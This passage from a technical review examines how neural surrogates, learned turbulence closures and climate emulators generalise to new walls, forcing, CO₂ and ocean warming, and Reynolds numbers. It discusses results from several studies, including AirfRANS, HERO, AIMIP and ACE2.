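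It is less clear how much of this carries over to turbulence. Shikhman used one linear, steady equation, one type of network and one random seed. In a real flow, adding a constant velocity to one wall drags the fluid past the other walls and produces a different flow.

He also stopped his reference solver early. It used Jacobi iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each grid value from its neighbours, so information travels inward slowly. For these boundary types, the slowest-decaying part of the initial error shrinks by only about 0.03% per iteration. He ran 220 iterations for the training data and 320 for the test data, and roughly 90% of that part remains even after 320. Unless the solver started close to the answer, the targets were only partly converged, and a shift of the edge values would not have fully reached the interior. The difference in iteration counts probably inflates the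 errors of 0.078 and 0.102 somewhat, but it affects every test alike, so it can hardly account for the sixfold jump.

### An operator with explicit boundary inputs

Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, then addressed time-dependent equations. Their network takes the equation's parameters, the boundary type and the boundary values as inputs. An attention module combines the boundary inputs with the network's current internal state and converts all boundary types into one internal representation, so the rest of the network needs to handle only one kind of boundary.

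The new operator was trained on the heat equation and on advection (a substance carried along by a given velocity field), with a mix of periodic boundaries, prescribed values and prescribed fluxes between −10 and 10. With the equation's parameters fixed, its squared error after ten rollout steps, divided by the variance of the true field, was 0.078 on heat and 0.056 on advection. Taking square roots, its typical error was still 28% and 24% of the field's standard deviation.

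A plain transformer with no boundary inputs came surprisingly close on the heat equation when it received enough history. Its score improved from 0.233 with two past frames to 0.157 with five and 0.092 with ten. A model can infer a hidden boundary from past frames, just as it can infer a hidden force. Li, Sun and Wang point out that this cannot work for a boundary that changes unpredictably during the forecast, since no past frame contains its future values.

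When the advection velocity varied as well, the full model scored 0.080. Removing the boundary module, and with it all boundary information, raised the score to 0.336, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. Li, Sun and Wang then tested the model on boundary values outside the training range, between 10 and 15 in size, and on velocity fields weaker or stronger than any in training. Its score rose only from 0.080 to 0.083, while the competing models scored between 0.28 and 0.54.

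This is the best out-of-distribution boundary result among these operator studies, but the test is easier than it looks. Advection is linear in the quantity being carried, so larger boundary values mostly produce scaled-up versions of familiar solutions. Larger values can also raise the variance in the denominator, which lowers the normalized error for the same absolute error. Li, Sun and Wang generated most of their own data because existing benchmarks rarely vary the boundaries, but all their Navier–Stokes runs used periodic boxes, so their results provide no evidence about flow near a new wall.

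### Larger boxes and steeper wings

In an early test on turbulent flow, Stachenfeld and colleagues changed only the size of the domain. They simulated a layer in which hot, thin gas mixes with cold, dense gas and radiates heat away. As the layer cools, it draws in gas from the thin side at a speed called the cooling velocity, which depends on the width of the box. They trained three copies of a convolutional network at a width of 0.75, and none predicted the right cooling velocities at other widths. Training on several widths helped, but far beyond the training range the results differed between copies.

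A wider box has room for larger eddies, which were absent from the network's training data. The equations inside the box are the same, and a convolutional network can run on a larger grid unchanged. In a compressible gas, pressure travels at a finite speed, so the exact update over a short enough step does not depend on distant walls. A network that had learned that update for all states would therefore have worked in the wider box. The surrogate was least reliable in wide boxes, where a substitute for the solver would have been most useful. Stachenfeld and colleagues were interested in them because the flow changes character there and simulating it directly takes an almost prohibitive amount of computation.

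AirfRANS, a dataset of RANS solutions for airfoils, offers a more practical test. A surrogate trained on it predicts the average flow that a conventional closure gives. One of the dataset's tests uses angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) that are absent from the training data. A steeper angle changes the pressure along the wing's upper surface and can move or trigger separation. *Advectra* (Koren, Hofmann and Kissas, 2026) reports lift errors on AirfRANS for its own network and a range of competitors. Fourteen of these networks have scores on both familiar conditions and unseen angles.

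All fourteen models did worse at unseen angles, where their errors were 1.4 to 2.9 times as large. The relative error in lift rose from 4.8% to 9.3% for Advectra, from 10.3% to 15.0% for Transolver, a widely used transformer, and from 22.5% to 65% for MeshGraphNet, an older graph network. Twelve of the fourteen did even worse at unseen Reynolds numbers, where Advectra's error was 18% and MeshGraphNet's was 177%.

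Koren and colleagues also report how well each network ranks the airfoils by lift. For Advectra, the rank correlation fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9975 at unseen angles, although the lift error nearly doubled. An engineer could still use such a model to find which of several wings lifts most, but would have to check the model's predictions if the lift itself mattered. Part of the increase in error may come from the new angles being harder to predict, and this cannot be separated from a failure to generalise using these scores. In this comparison, the networks that did best on familiar conditions were generally also the best on new ones.

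### Closures on new shapes

Adapting to a new shape is easier for a learned closure than for a full surrogate, because the solver handles the new walls and the pressure. The network supplies only the turbulent stress, usually from local quantities such as the strain rate (how fast the mean flow stretches and shears the fluid) and the rotation rate.

Yuan and Li (2026), in *Self-scaling tensor basis neural network for Reynolds stress modeling of wall-bounded turbulence*, suggest why even this often fails. Near walls, the same local velocity gradient can occur in different states of turbulence, so it does not determine the stress. Earlier networks of this kind also scaled their inputs by a turbulence time scale that requires the dissipation rate, which is hard to predict close to a wall. Yuan and Li instead divide the strain $\mathbf{S}$ and the rotation $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ by $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{S}\|^2+\|\boldsymbol{\Omega}\|^2}$.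 The squared magnitudes of the two scaled quantities add up to one everywhere, so both stay within a fixed range even if the layer at a new wall is thinner or faster.

In channels and over periodic hills, Yuan and Li's network generalized to higher Reynolds numbers and to geometries outside its training data. RANS simulations using it predicted separation and reattachment better than simulations using the older network or two conventional closures. Yuan and Li limit the claim to such canonical flows. Scaling makes inputs from different walls comparable, but it cannot supply information missing from the local gradient, such as what happened to the fluid upstream.

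In *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training*, Zhang, Käufer and colleagues (2026) changed the shape more drastically. They ran three-dimensional, turbulence-resolving simulations of the flow past a circle, an ellipse, a square, a diamond and two triangles at a Reynolds number of 10,000, and averaged the results. They then trained four closures. One maps local velocity gradients and the distance to the wall directly to a stress. Two also track how the mean flow carries turbulent energy downstream, with either a prescribed or a learned length scale for the eddies. The last predicts the force that the stress exerts on the mean flow, without computing the full stress.

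During training, a separate network represented the mean flow around each shape and had to satisfy the RANS equations, and all shapes shared one closure. Zhang and colleagues then froze the closure's weights and put it into an ordinary finite-element solver. For the main test, they trained on five shapes and ran the solver on the sixth, repeating this for each shape. The table gives average errors, first for closures trained on the test shape alone and then for closures trained on the other five. SST $k$–$\omega$ is a conventional closure, which they did not retrain.

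| Closure | Error in streamwise mean velocity | Error in drag |
|---|---|---|
| Local stress | 5.6% → 7.2% | 16.7% → 13.7% |
| Transported energy, prescribed length | 3.8% → 7.4% | 6.4% → 13.0% |
| Transported energy, learned length | 2.8% → 7.9% | 7.6% → 11.7% |
| Force | 3.8% → 5.1% | 12.4% → 7.0% |
| SST $k$–$\omega$ | 21.5% | 15.5% |

On new shapes, every learned closure predicted the mean velocity far better than SST did. This is strong evidence that some of what the closures learned carried over, although the SST runs used a different solver and mesh, which may explain some of the gap. The closure with the learned length scale fitted its own shape best but lost the most accuracy on new ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local closure generalises worst. This is true for turbulent energy, where its error was 61%, about twice that of the two transported-energy closures, but it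 predicted streamwise velocity slightly better than both.

A model can predict drag accurately even when it gets the flow wrong, because drag adds up the pressure over the whole surface and errors in different places can cancel. On the ellipse, with the prescribed length scale, one component of the predicted stress was 97% off, yet the predicted drag was 0.62 against a true 0.61. The ellipse was the hardest shape for the stress closures, which is consistent with the difficulty of predicting where a flow leaves a smooth surface. Cancellation may also help explain why the force closure predicted drag better on new shapes than on the shapes it was trained on, as may its having five shapes to learn from instead of one. Even so, its drag was 19% too low on the square, where SST's was 15% too high. The force it was trained to predict was still wrong by 65% along the stream and 54% across it.

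The closures also needed smoothed inputs to run in the solver. In a test on the circle, the solver with the local closure converged within 500 iterations only after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the velocity gradients that entered the network. They chose the amount of smoothing and kept it constant for all shapes. Varying it between a quarter and twice the chosen value moved the circle's drag from 1.10 to 1.35, around a true value of 1.21. That range is wider than most of the differences in drag error between the closures.

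The six shapes are also more alike than they sound. The diamond is the square turned by 45 degrees, and a closure tested on the ellipse had trained on the circle. All six are blunt bodies in a uniform stream, at a single Reynolds number and with a symmetric average wake. Leaving one out therefore tests transfer between similar flows, and is little evidence of how a closure would perform on a wing or inside a duct.

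## New forcing

A new force acts on all the fluid at once, unlike a new wall, which changes a flow from its edges inward. Turbulence dies out without a continuing supply of energy, and the force determines how fast that energy arrives and at what eddy size.

### What a force determines

Multiplying the momentum equation by the velocity and averaging over a periodic box gives the energy budget

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \langle\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{u}\rangle - \nu\langle|\omega|^2\rangle - 2rE, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\langle|\mathbf{u}|^2\rangle.$$

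Convection and pressure drop out because they only move energy from place to place or from one eddy size to another. The last term comes from a drag $-r\mathbf{u}$, which two-dimensional simulations often include because energy would otherwise pile up in the largest eddies. In a steadily driven flow, the average input $\langle\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{u}\rangle$ equals the average loss to viscosity and drag. The input depends on the flow as well as the force, because fluid gains energy when it moves with the force and loses it when it moves against the force.

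In strong turbulence, convection roughly balances a force of amplitude $F$ acting over a length $\ell$, so the typical speed $U$ satisfies $U^2/\ell \sim F$. The speed then grows as $\sqrt{F\ell}$ and the energy input as $FU$, or $F^{3/2}\ell^{1/2}$. A force that is 50% stronger raises the speed by about 22% and the energy input by about 84%. In a slow, viscous flow, the same increase in force would raise the speed by 50%.

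Changing the wavenumber of the force moves the scale at which energy enters the flow, so eddies of the same size can behave differently. If the force has 25 wavelengths across a two-dimensional box, eddies a tenth of the box wide are larger than the forcing scale and gain energy from smaller eddies. If it has only four, eddies of that width are smaller than the forcing scale, in the range where vorticity stretches into thin filaments.

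The response also depends on how fast the force changes. If the force on the single Fourier mode from the earlier example oscillates, so that $u' = -ru + F\cos\Omega t$, the amplitude of $u$ settles at $F/\sqrt{r^2+\Omega^2}$. With $r = F = 1$, this is close to 1 for a very slow oscillation, 0.71 for $\Omega = 1$ and 0.10 for $\Omega = 10$. The mode also passes through most values twice per cycle, once rising and once falling. A model that receives only $u$ has the same input in both cases, so squared-error training makes it predict the average of the two.

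If a steady force changes by $\delta\mathbf{f}$, the velocity after a short step $\Delta t$ changes by about $\delta\mathbf{f}\,\Delta t$, excluding any part of the force that pressure cancels. A surrogate that receives only the current state omits this change at every step, so its predictions don't move to the new attractor, just as the single mode's prediction stayed at 1 when the force doubled.

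### Closures moved to a new forcing

A learned closure should cope better, because the solver around it applies the new force. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, ran the cleanest controlled test of whether that is enough. They simulated two-dimensional turbulence in a periodic box using

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t} = \frac{\nabla^2\omega}{Re} - r\omega - \mathcal{N}(\omega,\psi) - \big[n_f\cos(n_f y) + m_f\cos(m_f x)\big],$$

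where $\mathcal{N}$ is convection and $\psi$ the streamfunction, whose contours follow the flow direction. The factors $m_f$ and $n_f$ in front of the cosines keep the push on the fluid equally strong at every wavenumber. On a coarse grid, the equation needs a closure for

$$\Pi = \mathcal{N}(\overline{\omega},\overline{\psi}) - \overline{\mathcal{N}(\omega,\psi)}.$$

The force does not appear in $\Pi$, so anyone who knew the full flow could calculate $\Pi$ without knowing the force. But the network received only $\overline{\omega}$ and $\overline{\psi}$ on a 128 × 128 grid. Its best estimate therefore depended on which small eddies usually accompany the large ones, and this relationship can change with the forcing.

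For each of three pairs of flows, Subel and colleagues trained an 11-layer convolutional network on 2,000 snapshots of one flow and then used it in a large-eddy simulation of the other.

| Training flow | New flow | Best layers to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying, $Re$ = 32,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4, $Re$ = 10,000 | 2 and 5 |
| Forced at wavenumber 4, $Re$ = 1,000 | Same forcing, $Re$ = 100,000 | 2 |
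| Forced at wavenumber 25 in both directions, $Re$ = 20,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4 in both directions, $Re$ = 20,000 | 2 |

Without retraining, the closure failed on all three new flows, even though the solver was given the correct force. The energy spectrum of each large-eddy simulation differed from that of the filtered DNS, most visibly at wavenumbers above 10. A closure trained from scratch on 2,000 snapshots of the new flow gave the right spectrum, so neither the new flows nor the network design caused the failure.

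Retraining one or two layers on 200 snapshots of the new flow, with the other weights fixed, closed the gap almost completely. This saves a great deal of data, but less computing than one might expect from 200 snapshots. In the forced flows, snapshots were 1,000 solver steps apart to make them nearly independent, so 200 of them still require about 200,000 steps of DNS at the new setting.

Only the third pair changes the force alone, because the first also adds drag and lowers the Reynolds number. Even there, the stated $Re$ of 20,000 is somewhat misleading because it is a fixed parameter in the equation. Stirring at wavenumber 4 instead of 25 makes the eddies at the stirring scale 6.25 times larger and, by the rough estimate $U \sim \sqrt{F\ell}$, 2.5 times faster, so a Reynolds number based on those eddies would be about 16 times higher. Real changes in forcing often alter the Reynolds number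 this way.

Although the model trained on decaying flow failed on forced flow, the learned correction of Kochkov and colleagues kept working when they switched the forcing off. The two results do not conflict, because Kochkov and colleagues tested the opposite change and combined the network and solver differently. Together, the results show that keeping a solver can be enough for a model to handle new forcing, but does not guarantee it.

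### Why retraining an early layer worked

People who retrain part of a network usually choose the layers nearest the output. The habit comes from image recognition, where early layers detect general features such as edges and late layers detect features specific to the training images. Subel and colleagues tried retraining every combination of one, two or three layers and found that early layers worked best. When the flow changed from decaying to forced, retraining layer 10, the last hidden layer, gave a simulation as poor as one with no retraining. When the forcing wavenumber changed, even retraining layer 10 worked well in the simulation, although retraining layer 2 worked slightly better.

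Their explanation uses the fact that a convolution in space is a multiplication in Fourier space, so each learned kernel acts as a filter that passes some wavenumbers and suppresses others. In all three pairs, the scales at which $\Pi$ differed between the old and new flows included the large ones, so retraining had to change the network's large-scale output. Retraining layer 2 did this by turning a few nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters, which let through only large-scale structure. Retraining layer 10 mostly produced more complicated filters, some of them band-pass or high-pass, and hardly changed the network's internal signals at wavenumbers below 10.

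It is less clear why layer 10 could not learn low-pass filters. Subel and colleagues found that the training loss on the new flow varied more smoothly with layer 2's weights than with layer 10's, and fell faster when they retrained layer 2. They connect this to spectral bias, which suggests that layer 2 is learning the large scales. They acknowledge that there is no complete theory of which layers learn which scales, and that the best layer to retrain may be specific to these flows and this network. In general, they recommend comparing the spectra of the two flows, and the loss around each layer's current weights, before choosing what to retrain.

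In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on an idealised two-layer ocean. The upper layer moves steadily over the lower one, and the difference in speed drives the eddies through an instability, without any external forcing. A parameter called the deformation radius sets the size of the eddies, so changing it resembles changing the forcing wavenumber. One of the new flows has a larger deformation radius, and two others have parameters that organise the water into long jets.

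A nine-layer network trained on 40,000 samples of the original flow underestimated the strength of the signal in its early layers when applied to each new flow, and the shortfall carried through to the output. Retraining only layer 2, with 2% or 10% as much data from each new flow, raised the signal in that layer and largely corrected the output spectrum.

In the upper water layer of this ocean model, the original network's closure terms correlated with the true ones on new flows about as well as those of a network trained on these flows, even though the original network predicted the wrong spectrum. The correlation alone would not have revealed this failure. Retraining also helped less when the closures were used in simulations than when the closure terms were compared directly. For one new flow, the original and retrained closures did equally well in simulations. Darman and colleagues point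 out that the solver's artificial damping of the smallest scales can hide the effect of a better closure.

### A surrogate under a stronger force

Full surrogates replace the solver, so they must account for a new force themselves. In *HERO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on Kolmogorov flow, in which a fixed sinusoidal force drives a two-dimensional fluid. They trained a small Fourier neural operator, with about 30,000 weights, on 50 simulations, all with forcing amplitude 1.0 and viscosity 0.01. They then evaluated it without further training, with the amplitude raised to 1.5 in one test and the viscosity lowered by a third in another.

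HERO is a training method that adds a penalty, which is larger when the network's current rollout fails to improve on a poor one, such as a rollout from an earlier stage of training. The comparison methods are ordinary one-step training, push-forward training (which trains the network on short rollouts of its own predictions) and recurrent training (which also feeds predictions back into the network). All four methods use the same network.

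The main score, GM100, is the geometric mean of the relative $L^2$ errors at the first 100 steps, so a few very large errors late in the rollout do not dominate. A second score, the stability horizon, is the number of steps before the relative error first exceeds 10%. The table gives GM100, where lower is better.

| Training method | Original setting | Viscosity lowered by a third | Force raised by half |
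|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.220 | 1.487 | 1.603 |
| Push-forward | 1.002 | 1.194 | 1.318 |
| Recurrent | 1.071 | 1.266 | 1.374 |
| HERO | 0.565 | 0.742 | 0.809 |

HERO has the lowest error in every column, including at the original setting. Under the stronger force, its error rises by 43%, compared with 28% to 32% for the other methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that HERO improves robustness outside the training distribution, but these scores do not show that it makes the surrogate less sensitive to the force. Nothing in the method would provide information about a force absent from the training data.

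The original setting was also hard for these networks. One-step training produced a relative error of 47% after the first step and a GM100 above 1, which is worse than predicting zero vorticity everywhere. Even with HERO, the stability horizon was only 3.4 steps, and it fell to 2.7 under the stronger force. Because the surrogates already failed within a few steps, the tests provide little evidence of how a good surrogate would respond to new forcing.

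Two unrelated fields of equal size, each averaging to zero, differ by a relative error of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. After 200 steps under the stronger force, HERO's error was 1.34, so this score doesn't show whether the model had reached the new attractor or merely produced a field of about the right size. The one-step model's error reached 2.47, which is possible only if the predicted field is at least about 1.5 times the size of the true one, so this model had the wrong amplitude as well as the wrong eddies. The energy spectrum, which Subel and colleagues used, would better test whether a model has adjusted to a new force.

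The shifts in forcing and viscosity are also related. Substituting $\mathbf{u} = \lambda\mathbf{v}$ and $t = s/\lambda$ into the momentum equation, with $\lambda = \sqrt{1.5}$, turns the stronger force back into the original one but makes viscosity and drag 18% lower and each time step 22% longer. Raising the force by half is therefore equivalent to cutting viscosity by less than in the other test, with less drag and longer steps. It still increased every model's error more than the lower viscosity did, possibly because the faster flow took the network's inputs further outside their training range.

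### Weather and climate emulators over a warmer ocean

The atmosphere is a turbulent flow whose forcing is changing. Sunlight supplies the energy, and greenhouse gases slow the loss of heat to space. Many experiments also prescribe the sea surface temperature. This is strictly a boundary condition, but climate scientists treat it as a forcing because the ocean heats and moistens the air above it.

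An emulator is a learned model of the atmosphere, usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators from six groups. The protocol called for training on ERA5 data up to 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2024, with observed sea surface temperatures as input. Most emulators reproduced the average climate of the training period more closely than GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model, but only the emulators had been trained on ERA5. They also responded well to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which occurs many times in the training data.

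The groups then warmed the whole ocean by 2 or 4 kelvin (K). No observations exist for such a world, but physics-based models consistently predict that the air over the sea would warm about as much as the water, and the land more. NeuralGCM, which combines a solver with learned components, came fairly close to this at its higher output resolution. DLESyM, which is entirely learned, did too, so a built-in solver was not essential. Two versions of ArchesWeather warmed but lacked the extra warming over land. The remaining three emulators, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5, warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land. Some emulators used placeholder sea temperatures over land that stayed fixed when the ocean warmed, but Henn and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the differences.

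These emulators are an example of the underdetermination problem. They all fit much the same historical record but gave very different answers once the ocean was warmer than in that record.

Even the better results have flaws. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that NeuralGCM's air near the surface warmed by 0.86 K for each kelvin of ocean warming, less than in conventional models. The pattern of warming through the lower atmosphere was broadly right, but the air higher up cooled strongly, which was probably unphysical. In the historical record, the lower atmosphere warmed while the stratosphere above it cooled, so a model trained on that record can learn to associate a warm ocean with a cold stratosphere.

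Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found a similar effect in the historical runs. Most emulators cooled the stratosphere although they received neither carbon dioxide (CO₂) nor ozone as input. One emulator followed the observed, roughly 14-monthly reversals of the winds high above the equator, but only during its training years, which suggests that it had memorised their timing. The best emulators captured land warming and the vertical structure of tropical warming as well as physics-based models did. Others barely warmed, and the spread between emulators was two to six times that between physics-based models.

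An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), found that both ACE2 and NeuralGCM reproduced the faster warming of the Arctic and land. It also found discrepancies in heat extremes, regional drying and the warming of the upper tropical atmosphere. A correct global trend is therefore weak evidence that an emulator has the regional changes right.

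### Separating carbon dioxide from ocean warming

Henn and colleagues excluded CO₂ from the inputs because it rises almost steadily, so a network can infer the date from it and learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños. ACE2, from the research institute Ai2, reproduced the historical warming when it received CO₂. Its successor, ACE2.1, did not receive CO₂ and underestimated the warming even in the training years.

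Physics-based models reproduce the historical warming from observed ocean temperatures even with CO₂ held at its pre-industrial level. ACE2.1 therefore had the information it needed but did not use it properly. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by hiding up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step, so that the network could not depend on any one of them. They also subtracted the global mean surface temperature from every temperature field, supplied it as a separate input and added it back to the output. The subtraction resembles the fix for shifted edge values in the Poisson problem, but uniform warming changes more than the atmosphere's temperature, because warmer air can hold more moisture.

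With the mean subtracted in both versions, masking reduced the error in the warming trend for 2015 to 2024 from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade. The emulator still warmed too slowly, and its total atmospheric water drifted further from ERA5.

A short calculation shows why a correlated input causes trouble. Suppose the air warms by $T = aS + bC$, where $S$ is ocean warming and $C$ the number of doublings of CO₂. If $C = cS$ throughout training, then

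$$T = (a + bc)\,S,$$

and the data determine only the sum $a + bc$. Warming the ocean by 4 K with CO₂ unchanged should give $4a$, while quadrupling CO₂ before the ocean has had time to warm should give $2b$. The training data determine neither.

Emulators trained this way succeed and fail where we would expect from the formula. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained an emulator on simulated climates that had settled at one, two and four times a recent CO₂ level. They coupled it to a slab ocean, a simplified ocean that exchanges heat with the air but has no currents. The emulator accurately reproduced a settled climate at three times the CO₂, including extreme rainfall, although that level was not in its training data. When CO₂ rose by 2% a year, the emulator followed the trends at the surface and in the lower and middle atmosphere, but its stratosphere changed in sudden,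 unphysical jumps.

The emulator did much worse when CO₂ was quadrupled abruptly. It reached the correct final climate, but most of the atmosphere switched to that climate almost immediately, before the ocean had warmed, and energy was not conserved. In the training data, quadrupled CO₂ had always come with a warm ocean. Another version of the emulator, trained on historical conditions, wrongly cooled the land when the ocean warmed without a rise in CO₂.

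Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, then generated data in which sea surface temperature and CO₂ varied independently. They ran nine five-year simulations with a physics-based model. In each, the ocean warmed by 1 K a year, while CO₂ jumped every 30 days to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level, which was one, two or four times the recent concentration. They mixed these runs with part of the older training data and added a correction that conserves energy.

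The resulting emulator was accurate for a 4 K warmer ocean and for an abrupt quadrupling of CO₂, and it remained accurate on the older tests. It needed about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier emulator. Clark and colleagues also trained versions without the new runs and versions without the energy correction, and concluded that the new runs were necessary to separate the effects of CO₂ and ocean temperature. This fits the calculation above, because conserving energy does not determine $a$ and $b$ separately.

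The improvement came from training on a wider range of conditions. The new simulations span up to 5 K of ocean warming and CO₂ from a quarter to sixteen times the recent level, so both tests lie within the training ranges. Reanalysis cannot supply such data because it contains only one history, in which CO₂ and ocean temperature rose together. The emulator therefore had to learn from a physics-based model, and it inherits that model's errors.

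Storms stronger than any in the training data pose a different problem, because the model may face a new state in a familiar setting. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent through a differentiable weather model to make small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022). The altered storm turned west toward the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other Atlantic hurricanes. These experiments show that a weather model can produce storms outside the observed record, but they do not test whether the real atmosphere would develop the same way from those starting conditions.

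## New viscosity and Reynolds number

Most of the airfoil networks that Koren and colleagues compared did worse at unseen Reynolds numbers than at unseen angles of attack, even though lowering the viscosity changes only one number in the equations and doesn't change the walls or the force. The viscous term $\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}$ contains two derivatives, so its strength depends on eddy size, and a new viscosity affects small eddies far more than large ones.

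### How much finer the flow becomes

In three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy of size $\ell$ that passes energy down the cascade at rate $\varepsilon$ has a speed of about $(\varepsilon\ell)^{1/3}$. It turns over in a time of about $\ell^{2/3}\varepsilon^{-1/3}$, while viscosity needs about $\ell^2/\nu$ to damp it. Large eddies break up long before friction can stop them. The cascade ends at the size $\eta$ where the two times are equal:

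$$\eta = \left(\frac{\nu^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \frac{L}{\eta} \sim Re^{3/4},$$

where the second formula uses $\varepsilon\sim U^3/L$. A tenfold rise in Reynolds number therefore widens the range of eddy sizes by a factor of $10^{3/4}$, or 5.6, and a grid that resolves all of them needs about 178 times as many points.

In two dimensions, the large eddies stretch vorticity into filaments at a rate of about $U/L$, regardless of how thin the filaments are. Viscosity stops the thinning at a width $\ell$ where $\ell^2/\nu \sim L/U$, so $L/\ell\sim Re^{1/2}$. The same tenfold rise in Reynolds number widens the range of scales by a factor of only 3.2, and the grid needs ten times as many points.

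The training data contain almost no motion in the new band of sizes, because the higher viscosity damped it. In the two-dimensional benchmark of Li and colleagues, for example, the box has sides of length 1 and frames are one time unit apart, so between frames viscosity multiplies the amplitude of a wave with $n$ wavelengths across the box by $e^{-\nu(2\pi n)^2}$. The table gives this factor, which leaves out what convection adds or removes.

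| Wavelengths across the box | $\nu = 10^{-3}$ | $\nu = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 8% | 78% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 57% |

A network trained at the higher viscosity can predict the 12-wavelength component badly without noticeably raising its training loss. At the lower viscosity, that component persists from frame to frame and affects the rest of the flow.

Networks fail when the viscosity rises as well as when it falls, so missing fine structure is not the only problem. *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators* (2026) tested an operator trained at $\nu = 0.01$ on the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional equation with convection and viscosity but no pressure. The mean error was 0.0042 at the training viscosity, 1.07 (about 254 times as large) at $\nu = 0.001$, and 4.87 (about 1,151 times as large) at $\nu = 0.1$. If these are relative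 errors, as is usual for this equation, the prediction at the highest viscosity was on average at least 3.9 times as large as the true field, as one would expect from a model that damps too little.

According to its statistical certificate, the operator's error should have been below 0.03 in at least 90% of cases. The error was below 0.03 in every test case at the training viscosity and in none at the other two. The starting states were of the same kind at all three viscosities, so they contained no information about the change in viscosity.

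### When the flow crosses a threshold

A higher Reynolds number can also change the kind of flow. Behind a cylinder, the wake is steady at low $Re$. At about 47 it starts to shed vortices from alternate sides in a regular rhythm, a transition called a Hopf bifurcation, according to *Studying oscillation death in two-dimensional cylinder-airfoil interactions with synchronization-theoretic autoencoder* (2026). Near the threshold $Re_c$, the strength $A$ of the oscillation approximately follows

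$$\frac{dA}{dt} = a(Re - Re_c)A - bA^3,$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$. Below $Re_c$, every disturbance dies out. Above it, $A$ settles at $\sqrt{a(Re-Re_c)/b}$, which rises steeply at first. With a threshold of 47, the oscillation is 1.7 times as strong at $Re = 50$ as at 48.

If all the training runs had settled into a steady wake, then $A = 0$ throughout, and the data would not determine $a$, $b$ or $Re_c$. If the runs include decaying disturbances, their decay rates at two Reynolds numbers determine $a$ and $Re_c$, so someone who knows the equation can predict the onset from data entirely below it. Nothing comparable would lead a network without the equation to predict that the decay will turn into growth.

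A small model can represent such a threshold. *Surrogate normal-forms for the numerical bifurcation and stability analysis of navier-stokes flows* (2025) describes a learned two-variable model that reproduces both the steady and the shedding wake and places the onset of shedding at $Re = 48.48$. Its largest error, 12%, was at $Re = 50$, just above the onset, where the amplitude changes fastest.

Closures can have thresholds too. Taghizadeh, Witherden and colleagues (2021) examined such thresholds in *Turbulence closure modeling with data-driven techniques*, using three existing formulas that give the turbulent stress from the normalized strain and rotation of the mean flow. One is a single smooth expression. The other two come from a cubic equation and use different solutions depending on whether strain or rotation dominates, so the formula changes at the boundary but the stress stays continuous.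 The researchers could generate as much data as they liked from these formulas, which is impossible with real turbulence.

A network with seven layers of seven neurons, trained on data from the whole range, learned one of the cubic formulas to within about 4%. In a larger network, with fifteen neurons per layer, the largest errors were mainly near the boundary. Taghizadeh and colleagues then trained networks of the smaller size only on the strain-dominated side. The average error on the other side was 4 to 12 times the size of the true value, depending on the activation function.

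Taghizadeh and colleagues concluded that bifurcations and nonlinearity together make closures hard to generalize, but their experiment supports only part of this. The one-sided networks had errors of 50% to 93% on their own training data, so poor fitting may account for much of the failure. They also did not run the same one-sided test on the smooth formula, which would have separated the effect of the bifurcation from that of ordinary extrapolation.

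### Why networks learn fine eddies slowly

Data at the new viscosity would supply the missing eddies, but a network would still be slow to learn them. Duraisamy explains spectral bias with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step that corrects a network's output at one point also changes it at another. For a wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the error in each Fourier mode shrinks independently:

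$$e_k(t) = e_k(0)\,e^{-\gamma\lambda_k t}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma\lambda_k},$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\lambda_k$ the kernel's eigenvalue for wavenumber $k$ and $t_k$ the training time needed to reduce the error to a fraction $\delta$ of its initial size. With smooth activation functions, $\lambda_k$ falls roughly as $k^{-2}$, so the training time grows as $k^2$.

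To test this, Duraisamy trained a four-layer network on the sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude, with $k$ = 1, 3, 7 and 15. The measured eigenvalues fell as $k^{-2.01}$, and widening the network generally does not change this rate of decay. The $k = 15$ wave took 158 times as many iterations to learn as the $k = 1$ wave, compared with 225 times under the $k^2$ rule. If the rule held for a turbulence surrogate, a tenfold rise in $Re$ would require about 32 ($5.6^2$) times as many iterations to learn the smallest eddies equally well. Each iteration would also use a larger grid.

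The rule may not apply as directly to surrogates. Duraisamy's network had to build a function from position alone, while a surrogate receives a field that already contains fine structure. A U-Net's skip connections copy much of that structure to the output. Duraisamy expects the bias to compound in operator learning, since the network must encode the input, transform it and decode the output. But the 158-fold difference comes from the simpler task of learning a function of position.

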